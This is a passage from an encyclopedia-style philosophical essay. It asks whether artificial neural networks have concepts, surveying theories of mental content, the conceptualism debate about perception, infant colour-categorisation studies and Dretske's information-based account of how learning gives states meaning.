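# Learning, conceptual content and whether artificial neural networks have concepts

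## What is being asked when we ask whether a network has concepts?

A concept is a constituent of thought that can recur in many different thoughts. Someone who thinks that birds fly uses the concepts BIRD and FLYING, which philosophers often write in capitals, and uses BIRD again in thinking that birds have feathers. An artificial neural network is a computer system that learns a task from examples instead of following rules that a programmer wrote for it. Networks now sort photographs, write prose and play games, and it is easy to describe them as having concepts. One might say, for example, that a network that picks out the birds among thousands of photographs has the concept BIRD. Whether that is literally true depends on what it takes to have a concept, which philosophers were arguing about long before such networks existed. Scientists have also asked whether animals and infants have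 concepts, as the talk *How would we know if a machine "has concepts"?* (2026) points out.

Computer scientists use the word "concept" differently. *Concept Component Analysis* (2026) defines a concept as a hidden variable behind a text, with each value corresponding to an attribute that people can interpret, such as the text's tense or topic. In that sense, a network "has" a concept roughly when a researcher can recover the variable from the network's internal activity. The philosophical sense requires more. *From Found to Designed* (2026), which proposes building concepts into language models on purpose, holds that the features researchers recover after training fall far short of human concepts. Even recovering the variables is difficult. Räz (2022), in *Emergence of Concepts in DNNs?*, reviewed the methods for finding concepts inside networks and judged them severely limited.

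### Content and error

A state has content when it represents something, or represents the world as being a certain way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Contents of Perception* compares the content of an experience to the contents of a newspaper, meaning what its stories convey, rather than to the contents of a bucket.

States with content can be wrong, just as newspaper stories can. Suppose a woman sees a red fish in a mirror without realising that it is a mirror. It looks to her as if there is a red fish in front of her, but the fish is behind her, so her experience is inaccurate. It would have been accurate if there had been a red fish in front of her, and that condition is its content.

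Whether a belief is true also depends on its content. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* (2004), Joan comes across a small fox and believes that there is a cat. Her belief is false, but if the same inner state had meant only that there was a small animal nearby, it would have been true.

The example also shows why error is hard to explain if a state represents whatever causes it. Cats usually cause Joan's state, but this time a small fox caused it. On this theory, the state means "cat or small fox", so Joan has made no mistake. The same reasoning rules out every other mistake she might make. A regular connection between a state and a thing is therefore not enough for the state to represent the thing, and many philosophers regard the capacity to misrepresent as essential to representation.

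Something can mislead people without having content. A car in the driveway may mislead someone into thinking that her neighbour is at home, but the car itself is not inaccurate. Similarly, a unit in a network that responds to cats, and occasionally to foxes, may mislead an engineer who takes it for a cat detector, but this doesn't settle whether the network itself has got anything wrong.

Some philosophers reject the perceptual example. Charles Travis holds that an experience presents a person with her surroundings, and that error arises only in what she takes them to be. On his view, the woman at the mirror judges falsely, but nothing is wrong with her experience. Most recent writing on perception assumes, against Travis, that experiences themselves can be accurate or inaccurate.

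### Three accounts of what concepts are

Philosophers disagree about what sort of thing a concept is, and the answer changes what to look for in a network. *Concepts* (Margolis and Laurence, 2023) sets out three main positions: concepts are mental representations, abilities, or abstract objects.

On the representation view, the default in cognitive science, a concept is a state inside the thinker that stands for something and combines with other such states, much as words combine in sentences. If Sue believes that Dave is taller than Cathy and that Cathy is taller than Ben, states standing for Dave, Cathy, Ben and their heights cause her to conclude that Dave is taller than Ben. Defenders say this explains how a train of thought can be both rational and a physical process in a brain, and how people can think an unlimited number of thoughts with a limited stock of concepts.

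If concepts are mental representations, whether a network has a concept of birds depends on whether it has an internal state that stands for birds and recurs, as the same type of state, when the network deals with birds in different contexts. Good performance would be evidence for such a state but would not constitute having one. Even a state that sorts things reliably might not be a concept. Shea (2024), in *Concepts*, points out that English speakers hear a sharp difference between the sounds "r" and "l" without needing a representation of "r" that they could use in deliberate thinking.

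According to the ability view, to have the concept CAT is to be able to tell cats from other things and to draw certain inferences about them. The view does not appeal to inner symbols, and its supporters doubt that inner representations explain anything. Michael Dummett argued that linking a word to a mental item doesn't help explain how a person understands the word, because we would still have to explain what gives the mental item its significance. Critics answer that the ability view does little to explain how thinking proceeds, or where the ability to think endless new thoughts comes from.

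On the ability view, we could test whether a network has concepts without examining its internal workings. Daniel Dennett observed that it might make perfect sense to say a chess program thinks it good to bring the queen out early, even though nothing in the program represents that principle. The test would still be hard to pass. A program that only labels photographs has at best half of the ability, because it can tell cats from dogs but draws no conclusions about cats. A program that writes text is much better at drawing such conclusions.

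Philosophers who take concepts to be abstract objects usually have in mind what Gottlob Frege called senses, which are ways of thinking about things. George Orwell and Eric Blair were the same man, yet "Orwell is Blair" can be news to someone, whereas "Orwell is Orwell" cannot. Christopher Peacocke therefore counts two concepts as different if swapping one for the other can turn an uninformative thought into an informative one. Since an abstract object can't be found inside a network or a brain, the question becomes whether the network grasps the concept, that is, whether it meets the conditions for possessing it. Opponents complain that "grasping" is only a metaphor until someone explains how a physical system can be related to an abstract object in this way.

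Another of Peacocke's reasons for his view is that there may be concepts humans are too intellectually limited ever to acquire. He doubts that someone who identifies concepts with mental representations can make sense of this. Margolis and Laurence reply that there can be types of representation that no mind has yet had. Both positions allow that a network might have concepts no person has.

Margolis and Laurence resist treating the dispute between the three accounts as a verbal one that separate labels would settle, because each account belongs to a larger view of how to explain minds and language. They do allow combinations, for instance one on which concepts are mental representations, sorted into types by the senses they express. Such a combination is convenient for discussing networks, since the relevant literatures use the word "concept" differently. Writers on perception without concepts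 tend to treat concepts as abstract parts of contents, while writers on how brains or machines represent things tend to treat them as internal states. We can translate between the two uses by saying that to have the concept BIRD is to have an internal state that contributes BIRD to the content of the thoughts in which it occurs.

### The conceptual constraint

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Nonconceptual Mental Content* (2003) describes the conceptual constraint, which is that one may specify the content of a belief only by using concepts that the believer has. For example, suppose a man believes that his car is in the driveway. A physicist could describe the same state of affairs as an arrangement of particles. That description would be just as true, but it would be a bad report of the man's belief, because he was not thinking about particles and may know nothing about them.

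Two ideas support the constraint. A report of someone's state should be faithful to how the world seems to that person, and how the world seems to a person depends on which concepts she has. Those who think that perception can represent without concepts accept the first idea but deny that concepts always determine how the world seems. The American philosopher Fred Dretske, in *Sensation and Perception* (1981), describes a keen-sighted child looking at daffodils beside a short-sighted teacher. The child may take in more information about the flowers than the teacher does. She sees daffodils but does not believe that they are daffodils, because she has not learned to recognise them.

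A creature can be in a conceptual state only if it has the concepts needed to specify the state's content. A nonconceptual state also represents the world, but a creature can be in it without having those concepts. Beliefs are the standard example of conceptual states. Perceptual experiences are the leading candidates for nonconceptual states, though whether they are nonconceptual is controversial.

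The constraint applies to how people talk about networks. Researchers who find a recurring pattern of activity in a network usually name it after what triggers it. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025) discusses a pattern that responds to mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and to pictures of it. "Golden Gate Bridge" is the researchers' concept. Using it to name the pattern is harmless, but using it to report what the model is thinking assumes that the model has the concept too, which needs an argument. Beckmann and Queloz offer one, and conclude that such patterns play a role comparable to that of human concepts.

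### How networks work

A network consists of simple units arranged in layers, with connections running from each layer to the next. Each connection has a number called its weight. A unit multiplies each incoming number by the weight of the connection it arrives on, adds up the results, applies a fixed rule to the sum and passes the outcome on (Millière and Buckner, *The Philosophy of Language Models*, 2026).

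An invented example shows how this can make a unit sensitive to something. The unit receives the brightness of two neighbouring points in a photograph, each on a scale from 0 to 1, with a weight of 2 on the left point and −3 on the right. It passes on positive sums and turns negative ones into zero. If the left point has brightness 0.9 and the right 0.1, the sum is 1.8 − 0.3, and the unit passes on 1.5. If the brightnesses are reversed, the sum is −2.5, and the unit passes on zero. It responds only when the left point is more than one and a half times as bright as the right, so it works as a crude detector of one kind of edge. Units in the next layer can combine many such edges, and later layers can build on those combinations. According to the usual story about networks that sort images, which Räz recounts, successive layers come to respond to textures, then to parts of things, then to whole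 animals.

A unit's activation is the number it passes on. An internal state of a network is a pattern of activations across its units while it processes an input. Activations change with every input, whereas weights normally stay fixed after training. If anything in a network is a concept in the representation theorist's sense, the natural candidate is a type of activation pattern that the weights make available and that recurs on many occasions. Similarly, on Shea's account, a person who thinks about birds twice has two instances of one type of representation.

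Training sets a network's weights. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses the example of a network that learns to tell male from female faces. It has an input unit for the brightness of each tiny area of a picture and two output units, one for each answer. Engineers assemble many pictures labelled with the correct answer. At the start the weights are arbitrary, and so are the answers. For each picture, a program measures how far the network's output is from the correct one and changes each weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. After many repetitions the network answers well on new pictures as well as old ones, although nobody specified which features of a face it should use.

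### Classifiers, language models and systems that learn from reward

That face-sorting network is an image classifier. People label its training images with the categories that interest them. If the network develops a state that responds to cats, it does so because someone labelled pictures of cats, and those pictures look as they do because of how real cats look.

A language model learns from text. Engineers cut the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the model assigns a probability to each possible next token given those before it. After "To be or not to", it should give a high probability to "be". The text supplies its own answer key, since the next token is already there on the page, and this makes it possible to train on trillions of words. A model with no other input meets cats only through what people have written about them. (Many current models take images as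 well, a complication that philosophical arguments about "language models" do not always keep in view.)

Other systems learn from reward. A program learning to play a video game tries moves and receives a score, and training adjusts its weights to make moves that led to higher scores more likely. The program is not given a list of correct moves. Its behaviour also partly determines what it encounters next, whereas a classifier trained on a fixed set of photographs has no influence over which ones it sees.

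Real systems mix these methods. Developers first train a chatbot to predict text, then train it on examples of good answers, and then on people's rankings of its responses, so that it comes to favour helpful and honest answers. This is one reason to distrust the argument that a language model only predicts tokens and therefore has no concepts, which Millière and Buckner call the redescription fallacy. The argument leaves out the later training, and it also treats the objective that shaped a system as a full description of what the system does. A model might come to represent birds because doing so helps it predict words about birds. Knowing the training objective is not enough to tell whether this has happened, so one has to study the trained model.

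Networks are an awkward case for Dretske's theory of the mind because training forms nearly all of their states that could be concepts. Dretske identified experiences with states that have the function of indicating something because of evolution, and thoughts with states that have such a function because of what the individual has learned. Skokowski, in *Review of Naturalizing the Mind*, illustrates the idea with a child who sees a tree for the first time. Her experience is the same as an adult's would be from the same spot, but only the adult believes that the thing is a tree. A network has no evolved senses, and whatever functions its states have come almost entirely from training. So if learned functions make states conceptual, a trained network seems to have concepts, and it may have them without any perceptual experience, whereas the child has the experience before she has the concept.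 If that conclusion is absurd, either the theory of concepts is wrong or training a network is not the kind of learning the theory requires.

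## Does perception represent the world without concepts?

If a child can see a tree before she has the concept TREE, then perception can represent things without concepts. The British philosopher Gareth Evans put this idea at the centre of a debate in 1982, when he described the information the senses deliver as nonconceptual. He thought this information becomes conscious only when it reaches a system that thinks, applies concepts and reasons. Most later writers dropped that claim. Nonconceptualists now hold that conscious experience itself can represent the world in ways the person has no concepts for. Conceptualists, of whom John McDowell and Bill Brewer are the best known, deny this.

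*Enzo and Me* (Roskies, 2004) illustrates the dispute with two friends, an expert and a novice, who taste the same Bordeaux. The expert notices strong tannins and a hint of butterscotch, while the novice can only say that it is the best red wine she has ever had. According to the conceptualist, the wine tastes different to them because the novice's concepts limit what she can taste. The nonconceptualist can say that it tastes the same to both and that only their judgements differ.

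### States and contents

In 2000 Richard Kimberly Heck pointed out that nonconceptualists conflate two claims. The first is that experiences, unlike beliefs, are nonconceptual states. The second is that experiences have a different kind of content from beliefs. Someone could accept the first claim and reject the second.

In *The Border Between Seeing and Thinking*, Block (2023) holds that a perception and a thought might share a content and differ in what the mind does with it. He compares the phrase "that circle" with the sentence "That is a circle". Each is right just in case the thing in question is a circle, but the sentence can serve as a premise in reasoning, whereas the phrase only picks something out. Robert Stalnaker reaches a similar view by identifying a content with the set of possible situations in which it would be true. Few believers have the concepts used in that theory, so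 for him all content is nonconceptual, and any difference between seeing and believing has to lie in the states rather than in their contents. His view also preserves the ordinary idea that people can believe exactly what they see.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out two arguments that the distinction collapses. José Luis Bermúdez asks why beliefs should require concepts and experiences should not, if their contents are of one kind. Answering that beliefs play a different role in the mind doesn't help much, since we would still want to know why that role requires concepts. A difference in content would explain why only beliefs require them. Josefa Toribio starts from the requirement that reports of a creature's state be faithful to how the creature apprehends the world. That depends on the creature's capacities, so we cannot properly attribute conceptual contents to a creature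 that has no concepts. If she is right, the claim about states implies the claim about contents.

Toribio's argument is unlikely to persuade Stalnaker, who doesn't think contents have to capture how anyone apprehends things. Bermúdez's question is harder to avoid. But Dretske's account of the child and the tree needs only the claim about states.

A state might be available only to people who have a certain concept even though the concept plays no part in the state. The blog post *Concept Possession Isn’t Good Enough* makes this point with an analogy to German bank accounts. You need an address to open one, but that requirement doesn't explain what a bank account is. The post therefore recommends asking whether a person has to use the concept to be in the state. Block agrees, and his argument from infants, discussed below, depends on it.

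### Two shades of red

Evans doubted that we have as many colour concepts as there are shades we can tell apart. A woman who looks at chips of two very similar shades, which philosophers call red27 and red29, can see that they differ. She judges that both are red, but unless she is a colour expert she has no concept of either shade. Her experience is therefore more specific than her concepts, and she did not need a concept of red27 to see it.

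McDowell replied that she does have a suitable concept, called a demonstrative concept, which she can express by looking at the chip and saying "that shade". In his view, when she then judges only that the chip is red, she moves from a more specific concept to a less specific one, and nonconceptual content plays no part.

However, a concept should be usable in more than one thought. McDowell accepts this, and says that the woman must be able to recognise the shade after the sample has gone. Yet people can discriminate many shades that they cannot re-identify. If someone takes the red27 chip away and shows her red29 a moment later, she may be unable to say whether the shade is the same, although she could see the difference if the chips were side by side. Block adds that a perception loses much of its detail within about half a second. If a demonstrative concept requires recognition, she saw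 red27 without having a concept of it.

Brewer and Philippe Chuard respond by loosening or dropping the requirement. This has some plausibility, because a concept that lasted only as long as the sample could still occur in several thoughts, such as "that shade is darker" and "that shade would suit the kitchen". Heck and Joseph Levine raise another objection, which applies even to short-lived concepts. They argue that a person has to see a colour before she can single it out as "that colour", so the experience must come before the concept. Brewer answers that neither comes first, because having the experience just is entertaining a content that contains the demonstrative concept. Block finds it puzzling how the concept would then come to refer to one shade and not another.

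Even if McDowell's reply worked, it would show only that people have concepts for every shade they see. The conceptualist also needs to show that they could not see the shades without those concepts. The argument from fine shades is limited too, because it does not count against every form of conceptualism. Green (2024), in *Perceptual Categorization and Perceptual Concepts*, distinguishes total conceptualism, on which all perception involves concepts, from a weaker view on which only perceptual categorisation does. A weak conceptualist can agree that we see red27 without a concept of it and still maintain that seeing it as red requires the concept RED.

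### Learning the concept RED

People seem to acquire concepts such as RED by seeing red things. Christopher Peacocke and others have suggested that this alone is trouble for conceptualists, because an experience cannot explain how someone acquired a concept if she needed the concept to have the experience. Roskies turned the suggestion into a full argument, which starts by supposing that conceptualism is true:

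1. Experience represents things only by means of concepts that the person has and uses.
2. If someone learns the concept RED, she learns it from experiences that represent something red.
3. So she uses concepts in having those experiences.
4. Either RED is among those concepts or they are all other concepts.
5. If RED is among them, she already has it, and the experiences cannot explain how she got it.
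6. If they are all other concepts, she has to build RED out of them, as someone might build BACHELOR out of MALE and UNMARRIED.
7. Nobody can build RED out of other concepts.
8. So nobody learns RED.

The same reasoning holds for any other simple concept that people apply by looking, listening or tasting. Roskies concludes that some experience is nonconceptual.

A conceptualist might say instead that learners acquire the concept RED when they first experience red. Roskies objects that this doesn't explain anything. A physical process in the brain might install the concept at that moment, but in her view that would not be learning. Classical conditioning requires no awareness and works even in sea slugs, whereas learning a concept, she holds, is something people achieve by drawing on what they are aware of in experience.

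This seems to me the most doubtful part of the argument. Someone could hold that processes outside awareness build concepts from information that never enters experience. Roskies replies that this leaves unexplained how the person becomes able to think with the concept. If she is right, training looks like the wrong kind of process to give a network concepts, since an algorithm that adjusts weights does not require the network to be aware of anything.

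The conceptualist's remaining option is to accept the conclusion and say that RED is innate. Experience might then trigger the concept without supplying its content, as Jerry Fodor once held. How plausible this is depends on the theory of concepts. If concepts that correspond to single words have no parts, as Fodor thought, then all of them have to be innate, including UMBRELLA, and it is hard to see how a finite genome could specify them. If most concepts are built from simpler ones, the conceptualist still needs all the perceptual ones to be innate, and there may be an enormous number of these, given how many shades and tastes people can tell apart. Many developmental psychologists accept a more modest set of innate concepts, such as those of an object and of small numbers. But they think children build the rest partly from perceptual information, and the conceptualist cannot say that perception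 supplies this information without concepts.

McDowell and Brewer do not want this conclusion in any case. McDowell describes infants as mere animals with a special potential, which they realise by learning a language. Brewer accepts that creatures incapable of conceptual thought develop into creatures capable of it, and that there must be some explanation of how, but he denies that the explanation has to include a layer of experience that infants and adults share. Their position is not contradictory, but it leaves them without an account of learning. Even if the argument works, it shows only that experience is nonconceptual while someone is learning, so an adult who already has the concept RED might still use it whenever she sees a tomato.

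### What infants see

Infants and animals appear to see much of what adults see, including brown trees and green grass. If they lack concepts of these things and their experiences resemble ours, then our experiences are at least partly nonconceptual too. Peacocke came to regard this as the most important argument for nonconceptual perception.

However, it is hard to show that a creature perceives something without having a concept of it. Block suggests that solitary wasps have no concepts, since their behaviour is rigid and nobody has shown that they can learn from reward, but a sceptic can reply that wasps may not really perceive either. Whether infants have concepts depends largely on what a concept is. If having the concept of an F only requires being able to tell Fs from other things, any evidence that an infant sees Fs is also evidence that she has the concept. On stricter standards,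 such as Evans's requirement that thinkers be able to recombine their concepts freely, infants may have few concepts or none.

Block tries to avoid this problem by comparing how the same infants respond to different properties. He argues that between about 6 and 11 months they see colours as belonging to categories but don't normally use colour concepts.

The evidence that infants see colour categories comes largely from looking times. Skelton, Catchpole and colleagues (2017), in *Biological origins of color categorization*, tested infants aged 4 to 6 months with 14 hues spaced around the colour circle. There were 179 infants, according to Science News' *Babies categorize colors the same way adults do*. Different groups saw different pairs of hues, 13 pairs in all (Skelton and Franklin, 2019, *Infants look longer at colours that adults like*). Each infant first watched two squares of one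 hue over eight trials, until it had become familiar, and then saw a new hue. Infants tend to look longer at what seems new to them. Skelton and colleagues inferred from which pairs produced longer looking at the new hue that infants divide the hues into five categories: red, yellow, green, blue and purple. The divisions matched ones common in the colour vocabularies of 110 languages.

Block supports the claim that infants don't use colour concepts with experiments on hidden objects. In *Object individuation*, Wilcox (1999) showed infants an object that passed behind a screen, and then either the same object or a different one came out. When the screen was too narrow to hide two objects, a change should have been surprising. Infants used shape and size to keep track of the object at 4.5 months and pattern at 7.5 months, but did not use colour until 11.5 months. In an experiment by Tremoulet,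 Leslie and Hall, two objects came out from behind a screen in turn and went back. When the screen lifted, 12-month-olds looked longer if an object's shape had changed, but not if its colour had. Block estimates that they had to remember the first object for about four seconds. This is too long for purely perceptual memory, so the infants must have been using the kind of memory used in reasoning, and that memory did not seem to include the objects' colours.

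Training changes the result. Wilcox and Chapa (2004), in *Priming infants to attend to color and pattern information*, showed infants that colour went with function, for instance by using a red container to pour salt and a green one to pound a peg. Infants of 7.5 months then looked longer when a red ball went behind the screen and a green ball came out. Block considers this compatible with his view because he claims only that infants don't normally use colour concepts. Green thinks it more likely that the infants already had the concepts and the training showed them colour was relevant, since acquiring a colour concept in a few minutes would be a much bigger step.

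Green also disputes both halves of Block's case. The looking-time results may reflect how infants remember colours rather than how they see them, and Skelton and colleagues themselves describe what they measured as recognition memory. Franklin and colleagues avoid this problem with an experiment on eye movements, which found that 4-month-olds look towards a coloured patch faster when the background belongs to a different colour category than when it is a different shade in the same category. But this might happen without any representation of green or blue as categories, if vision shifts every shade towards the nearest of a few favoured shades. For example, if two favoured shades are at 0 and 10 on a scale and vision shifts every shade a quarter of the way to the nearer one, shades at 4 and 6 look like 3 and 7. The gap between these shades, which lie on opposite sides of the category boundary,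 doubles from 2 to 4, while the gap between shades at 1 and 3, which lie on the same side, shrinks from 2 to 1.5.

On concepts, Green points to an experiment by Kaldy and Blaser that Block does not discuss. Kaldy and Blaser first found a colour difference and a shape difference that attracted infants' first glances equally often. A new group of 9-month-olds, who had no special training, then saw an object go behind a screen for two seconds before the screen was removed. The infants looked longer if either the colour or the shape had changed, and the effect of colour lasted for three trials while the effect of shape faded after one. Woods and Wilcox (2010), in *Covariation of color and luminance facilitate object individuation in infancy*, found that 7.5-month-olds reacted when colour and brightness changed together, but not when only one did. Infants in the earlier studies may therefore have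 noticed the changes in colour but not cared about them, since an object's apparent colour often changes when it moves into the shade.

I think this seriously weakens Block's argument from infants. A study of macaques, *The origin of color categories* (Garside, Chang and colleagues, 2024), complicates it further. Garside and colleagues reasoned that if human colour categories came from vision alone, macaques should have them too, because their eyes and brains encode colour as ours do. The monkeys shared no categories, though one had a category of its own. Garside and colleagues infer that shared categories depend on something like language, which is hard to reconcile with finding such categories in 4-month-old infants.

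Block has better evidence from an adult. It comes from only one patient, but it doesn't depend on what babies find surprising. A former car-paint expert had a stroke that left him severely impaired at naming the colours he saw. He would work out that a sample was red by reasoning that it was the colour of blood. But he could judge which colours belonged to the same category, at the low end of the normal range, and his success at naming a colour did not predict his success at categorising it. He still had his colour concepts, since he could state the typical colours of 16 out of 20 familiar objects. The connection between those concepts and what he saw seems to have failed, while his ability to sort colours largely survived.

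The dispute has little effect on Dretske's position. Green accepts that some perception is nonconceptual and questions only whether perception sorts things into categories without concepts. Dretske didn't think it did. He held that our senses distinguish hundreds of colours, which our concepts sort into a few dozen categories at most.

### Can experience justify beliefs without concepts?

McDowell's main argument for conceptualism concerns justification. If a woman sees a square tile and comes to believe that it is square, her experience gives her a reason for the belief. A knock on the head might have caused the same belief, but it would not have been a reason for it. McDowell and Brewer hold that only conceptual states can stand in rational relations to each other. Since experiences give us reasons for beliefs, they conclude that experiences must be conceptual.

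Heck replies that nonconceptual content can support a belief. The woman's experience is accurate only if the tile is a certain way, and the tile's being that way can make her belief more likely to be true, or even guarantee it. Peacocke argues that it is rational for her to rely on the experience because part of having the concept SQUARE is being disposed to apply it to things that look a certain way, and this way of looking is nonconceptual. She can also ask herself whether the way the tile looks is a good reason to call it square.

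Brewer responds that this doesn't explain how the woman recognizes her experience as a reason. This is easy to explain if the experience is conceptual, because she must already grasp how it bears on other things she might think in order to have it at all. The disagreement is therefore about whether a person must recognize her reasons as reasons in order to have them. If she must, it is hard to see how infants and animals could have any, but if not, the relations that Heck describes may be enough for her experience to give her a reason.

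Roskies also argues that conceptualists who avoid the argument from learning by appealing to innate concepts put at risk the justification that conceptualism was meant to secure. Suppose that RED is innate and that seeing a tomato merely triggers it. It is unclear why this triggering would justify anyone in believing that the tomato is red. Learning the concept from red things would at least connect it to them.

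### Insulation from what a person knows

Scientists also attribute content to states that are not experiences. In David Marr's theory of vision, an early stage of processing registers zero-crossings, which are mathematical features of the pattern of light that mark edges. Most people have no concept of a zero-crossing, and nothing they believe affects this stage. In 2006, Athanassios Raftopoulos and Vincent Müller proposed as a general criterion that a content is nonconceptual if and only if the mechanism that produces it is insulated from the rest of what the person knows. Müller had already argued in *There must be encapsulated nonconceptual content in vision* (2005) that infants could not begin to see unless vision contained such mechanisms. The Müller-Lyer illusion is a familiar sign of this insulation, because its two equal lines still look unequal to someone who has measured them.

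The criterion is attractive because psychologists can test it by finding out which stages of perception a person's knowledge affects. However, Michael Tye had already given an example that causes trouble for it, a well-known drawing that looks either like a vase or like two faces in profile. Someone's concept of a vase may help her to see the vase, so her experience is not insulated from what she knows. But if a person without that concept could see the figure in the same way, the experience is nonconceptual even when the concept helps to produce it.

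Similarly, when Hansen and colleagues asked people to adjust the colour of a pictured banana until it looked grey, they made it slightly blue. When it really was grey, it still looked a little yellow to them. Knowledge of bananas apparently affects how the picture looks. But, as Fiona Macpherson argues, someone who had never heard of bananas could experience that same yellow. An experience is nonconceptual if a person could have it without the relevant concept, whatever caused it on a given occasion. So nonconceptual content does not require insulation, at least in conscious experience.

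Being unaffected by later processing might still be sufficient for content to be nonconceptual. A unit in a neural network that responds to edges resembles the early stage in Marr's theory. If all the connections run forward, later layers cannot affect how the unit responds to a given picture, so its content would be nonconceptual by this criterion, if it has content at all. McDowell denies that even the corresponding processes in humans have content, and treats talk of content in the brain's inner workings as merely "as if". Most cognitive scientists take such talk literally.

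## How could learning give an internal state a meaning?

A child may be able to see a tree without any concepts, but to think that it is a tree she needs the concept TREE. Dretske argues that she gets this concept when learning gives a state in her brain the job of carrying a certain piece of information. He later called such a job an acquired function, to distinguish it from the systemic functions that evolution gives the senses. He developed this view in two books. *Knowledge and the Flow of Information* (1981) defines information and explains how a learner comes to sort it. *Explaining Behavior* (1988) adds reward and movement to show how a state's meaning could affect what an animal does.

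### Information

Dretske (1983), in *Précis of Knowledge and the Flow of Information*, starts from the mathematical theory of communication, which measures the information an event generates by how many possibilities it rules out. A throw of a fair die reduces six equally likely outcomes to one, so it generates log₂ 6, or about 2.6, bits. The figure is the same whether the die shows a three or a five. Dretske wanted to define what a signal conveys as well as how much, and he proposed this:

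A signal r carries the information that s is F if and only if the probability that s is F is 1 given r and what the receiver already knows (k), but less than 1 given k alone.

Here s is a particular thing, F is a property, k is whatever the receiver already knows about the possibilities, and the vertical bar means "given". A fuel gauge carries the information that there is petrol in the tank if, given the reading, it is certain that there is some. The second half of the definition is needed because a signal cannot inform someone of what she already knows. Background knowledge can also make a signal more informative. If a chess player knows that her opponent's knight is on one of two squares, and hears that it is not on the first, she learns that it is on the second.

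A signal carries information about its source only if the connection between them is lawful. If two telephones always rang at the same moment by coincidence, neither ring would carry information about the other. Similarly, if all the spheres in some place happen to be plastic, a brain state can still carry the information that a thing is spherical without carrying the information that it is plastic. This is possible because the state can depend lawfully on the thing's shape but not on its material. A person can likewise think that something is a sphere without thinking that it is plastic.

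One of Dretske's three reasons for insisting on a probability of 1 was that, with a lower threshold, a signal could carry the information that a thing is F and the information that it is G without carrying the information that it is both. Suppose that .9 were enough, and that a signal gave a probability of .91 to the thing's being F and .91 to its being G. If the two are independent, the probability that the thing is both is .91 × .91, or about .83, which is below the threshold.

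The second reason concerns chains of signals. Dretske held that if C carries the information that B, and B carries the information that A, then C carries the information that A. He called this the xerox principle, because a perfect copy of a perfect copy loses nothing. If a probability of .9 were enough to carry information, the principle would fail, since two links of .91 each can leave the probability of A given C below .9.

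Finally, any lower threshold would be arbitrary and would break the link between information and knowledge. Someone who draws a ball from a bag of 94 red balls and 6 white ones without looking at it does not know that it is red. Dretske saw no reason to say that she has the information that it is red.

An obvious objection is that nothing is ever certain, since the spring in a gauge might break or a person might be hallucinating. Dretske replied that we measure the flow of information against a background of conditions that we treat as fixed, much as we call a refrigerator empty although it is full of air. He accepted that the choice of conditions is somewhat arbitrary, and argued that our ordinary concept of knowledge is arbitrary in the same way. This standard still rules out many claims to knowledge. For example, a man who sees his son Jimmy come through the door doesn't know that it is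 Jimmy if it could have been Jimmy's twin, even if the twin rarely comes home at that hour.

### Analog and digital coding

Information in this sense cannot be false, because if the probability that s is F is 1, then s is F. Many things carry it, including tree rings and thermometers. Having concepts requires more than carrying information, and Dretske began by distinguishing two ways of carrying the same information.

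A signal carries the information that s is F in digital form if it carries no information about s beyond what follows from s's being F. If it carries more, it carries the information that s is F in analog form. (Engineers use the words differently, for discrete and continuous quantities.) The sentence "The cup has coffee in it" carries its information in digital form because it carries no further information about the cup. A photograph carries the same information in analog form because it can't show that there is coffee in the cup without also showing roughly how much there is and the cup's shape and colour.

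Dretske thought that experience differs from belief in much the same way. In his example, he looks at a red apple in a white bowl. His experience carries information about the apple's colour and size and about the things next to it. It also carries, in analog form, the information that the object is an apple, and his belief that it is an apple carries only that information. Experience can therefore contain information that never becomes part of a belief. Someone who glances around a room may see all 28 people in it without coming to believe that there are 28.

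Dretske called this conversion from analog to digital form "the essence of conceptualization" and held that it requires losing the surplus information. A system that keeps every detail treats every input as different from every other, so it has not classified anything. Dretske illustrates this with a device that signals to learner drivers when to change gear. A speedometer registers any whole speed from 0 to 99 miles per hour, and a converter turns the reading into one of four tones, the third of which sounds at any speed from 25 to 49. If all speeds are equally likely, the speedometer carries about 6.6 bits of information and the third tone carries only 2. Discarding the rest lets the device treat 32 and 43 miles per hour as the same, since both call for third gear.

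The device classifies speeds, but few people would say it has the concept of third gear. Dretske thought it lacked the concept because it couldn't learn. It can't change its ranges to sound a tone only between 30 and 35, for instance, even though the speedometer already supplies the information it would need. A child makes this kind of change when she learns to recognise the daffodils she already sees.

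### Teaching a child "bird"

Suppose a teacher shows a child many birds and other animals, and tells her when she identifies them correctly. The birds differ in colour, shape and posture, so her experiences of them differ too, but each experience carries the information that the thing in front of her is a bird. Dretske holds that the child eventually develops a type of internal state that responds only to this information, and that this type of state is her concept of a bird. When something she sees produces a state of this type, she believes that the thing is a bird.

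Later the child sees an aeroplane and says "bird". The aeroplane triggered another instance of the same type of state. This instance does not carry the information that there is a bird, since there isn't one. But it belongs to a type that developed to carry that information, so the child represents the aeroplane as a bird, and her belief is false.

Dretske compares the state to a patch of blue ink on a map. The ink means that there is water at a certain place because mapmakers use blue for that purpose, and it still means this if a careless mapmaker has put it where there is only dry land. Nobody decides what a state in a child's brain is for, as mapmakers do for blue ink, but Dretske thinks learning can give the state its role instead. He uses this idea to answer the problem of Joan and the fox. What a state represents depends on the role it acquired during learning, so something else can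 cause the state later without becoming part of what it represents. Critics have questioned ever since whether the lesson really gives the state the role of responding to birds, as opposed to birds and aeroplanes.

Dretske considered one version of this difficulty. When a child learns to recognise water, everything her teacher calls "water" also contains oxygen, by natural law. Why doesn't she acquire the concept of something containing oxygen? Dretske answered that she responds to the features of the samples that show they are water. We can check this by giving her rust or air, which also contain oxygen. If she doesn't call them water, she was not responding to the oxygen.

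This first theory leaves two things unexplained. One is how the child's brain develops the right state, which Dretske said was, as far as he was concerned, "a miracle". The other is how the state's content could matter to what the state does. Dretske thought that beliefs help to steer behaviour, but he traced a state's content to what it responds to and how it came to do so, in deliberate contrast to theories that look mainly at the behaviour a state produces.

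### The rat, the light and the lever

The second gap is serious because biology seems to leave content with no causal role. Suppose Fred walks into the kitchen because he believes there is beer in the fridge. His legs move because his muscles contract, and his muscles contract because of nerve impulses. Even if one of the brain states involved means that there is beer in the fridge, that meaning may do nothing to cause his movement. Rupert (2018), in *Representation and mental representation*, illustrates the worry with an opera singer whose voice breaks a glass. The sound waves break it, and the meaning of her words makes no difference.

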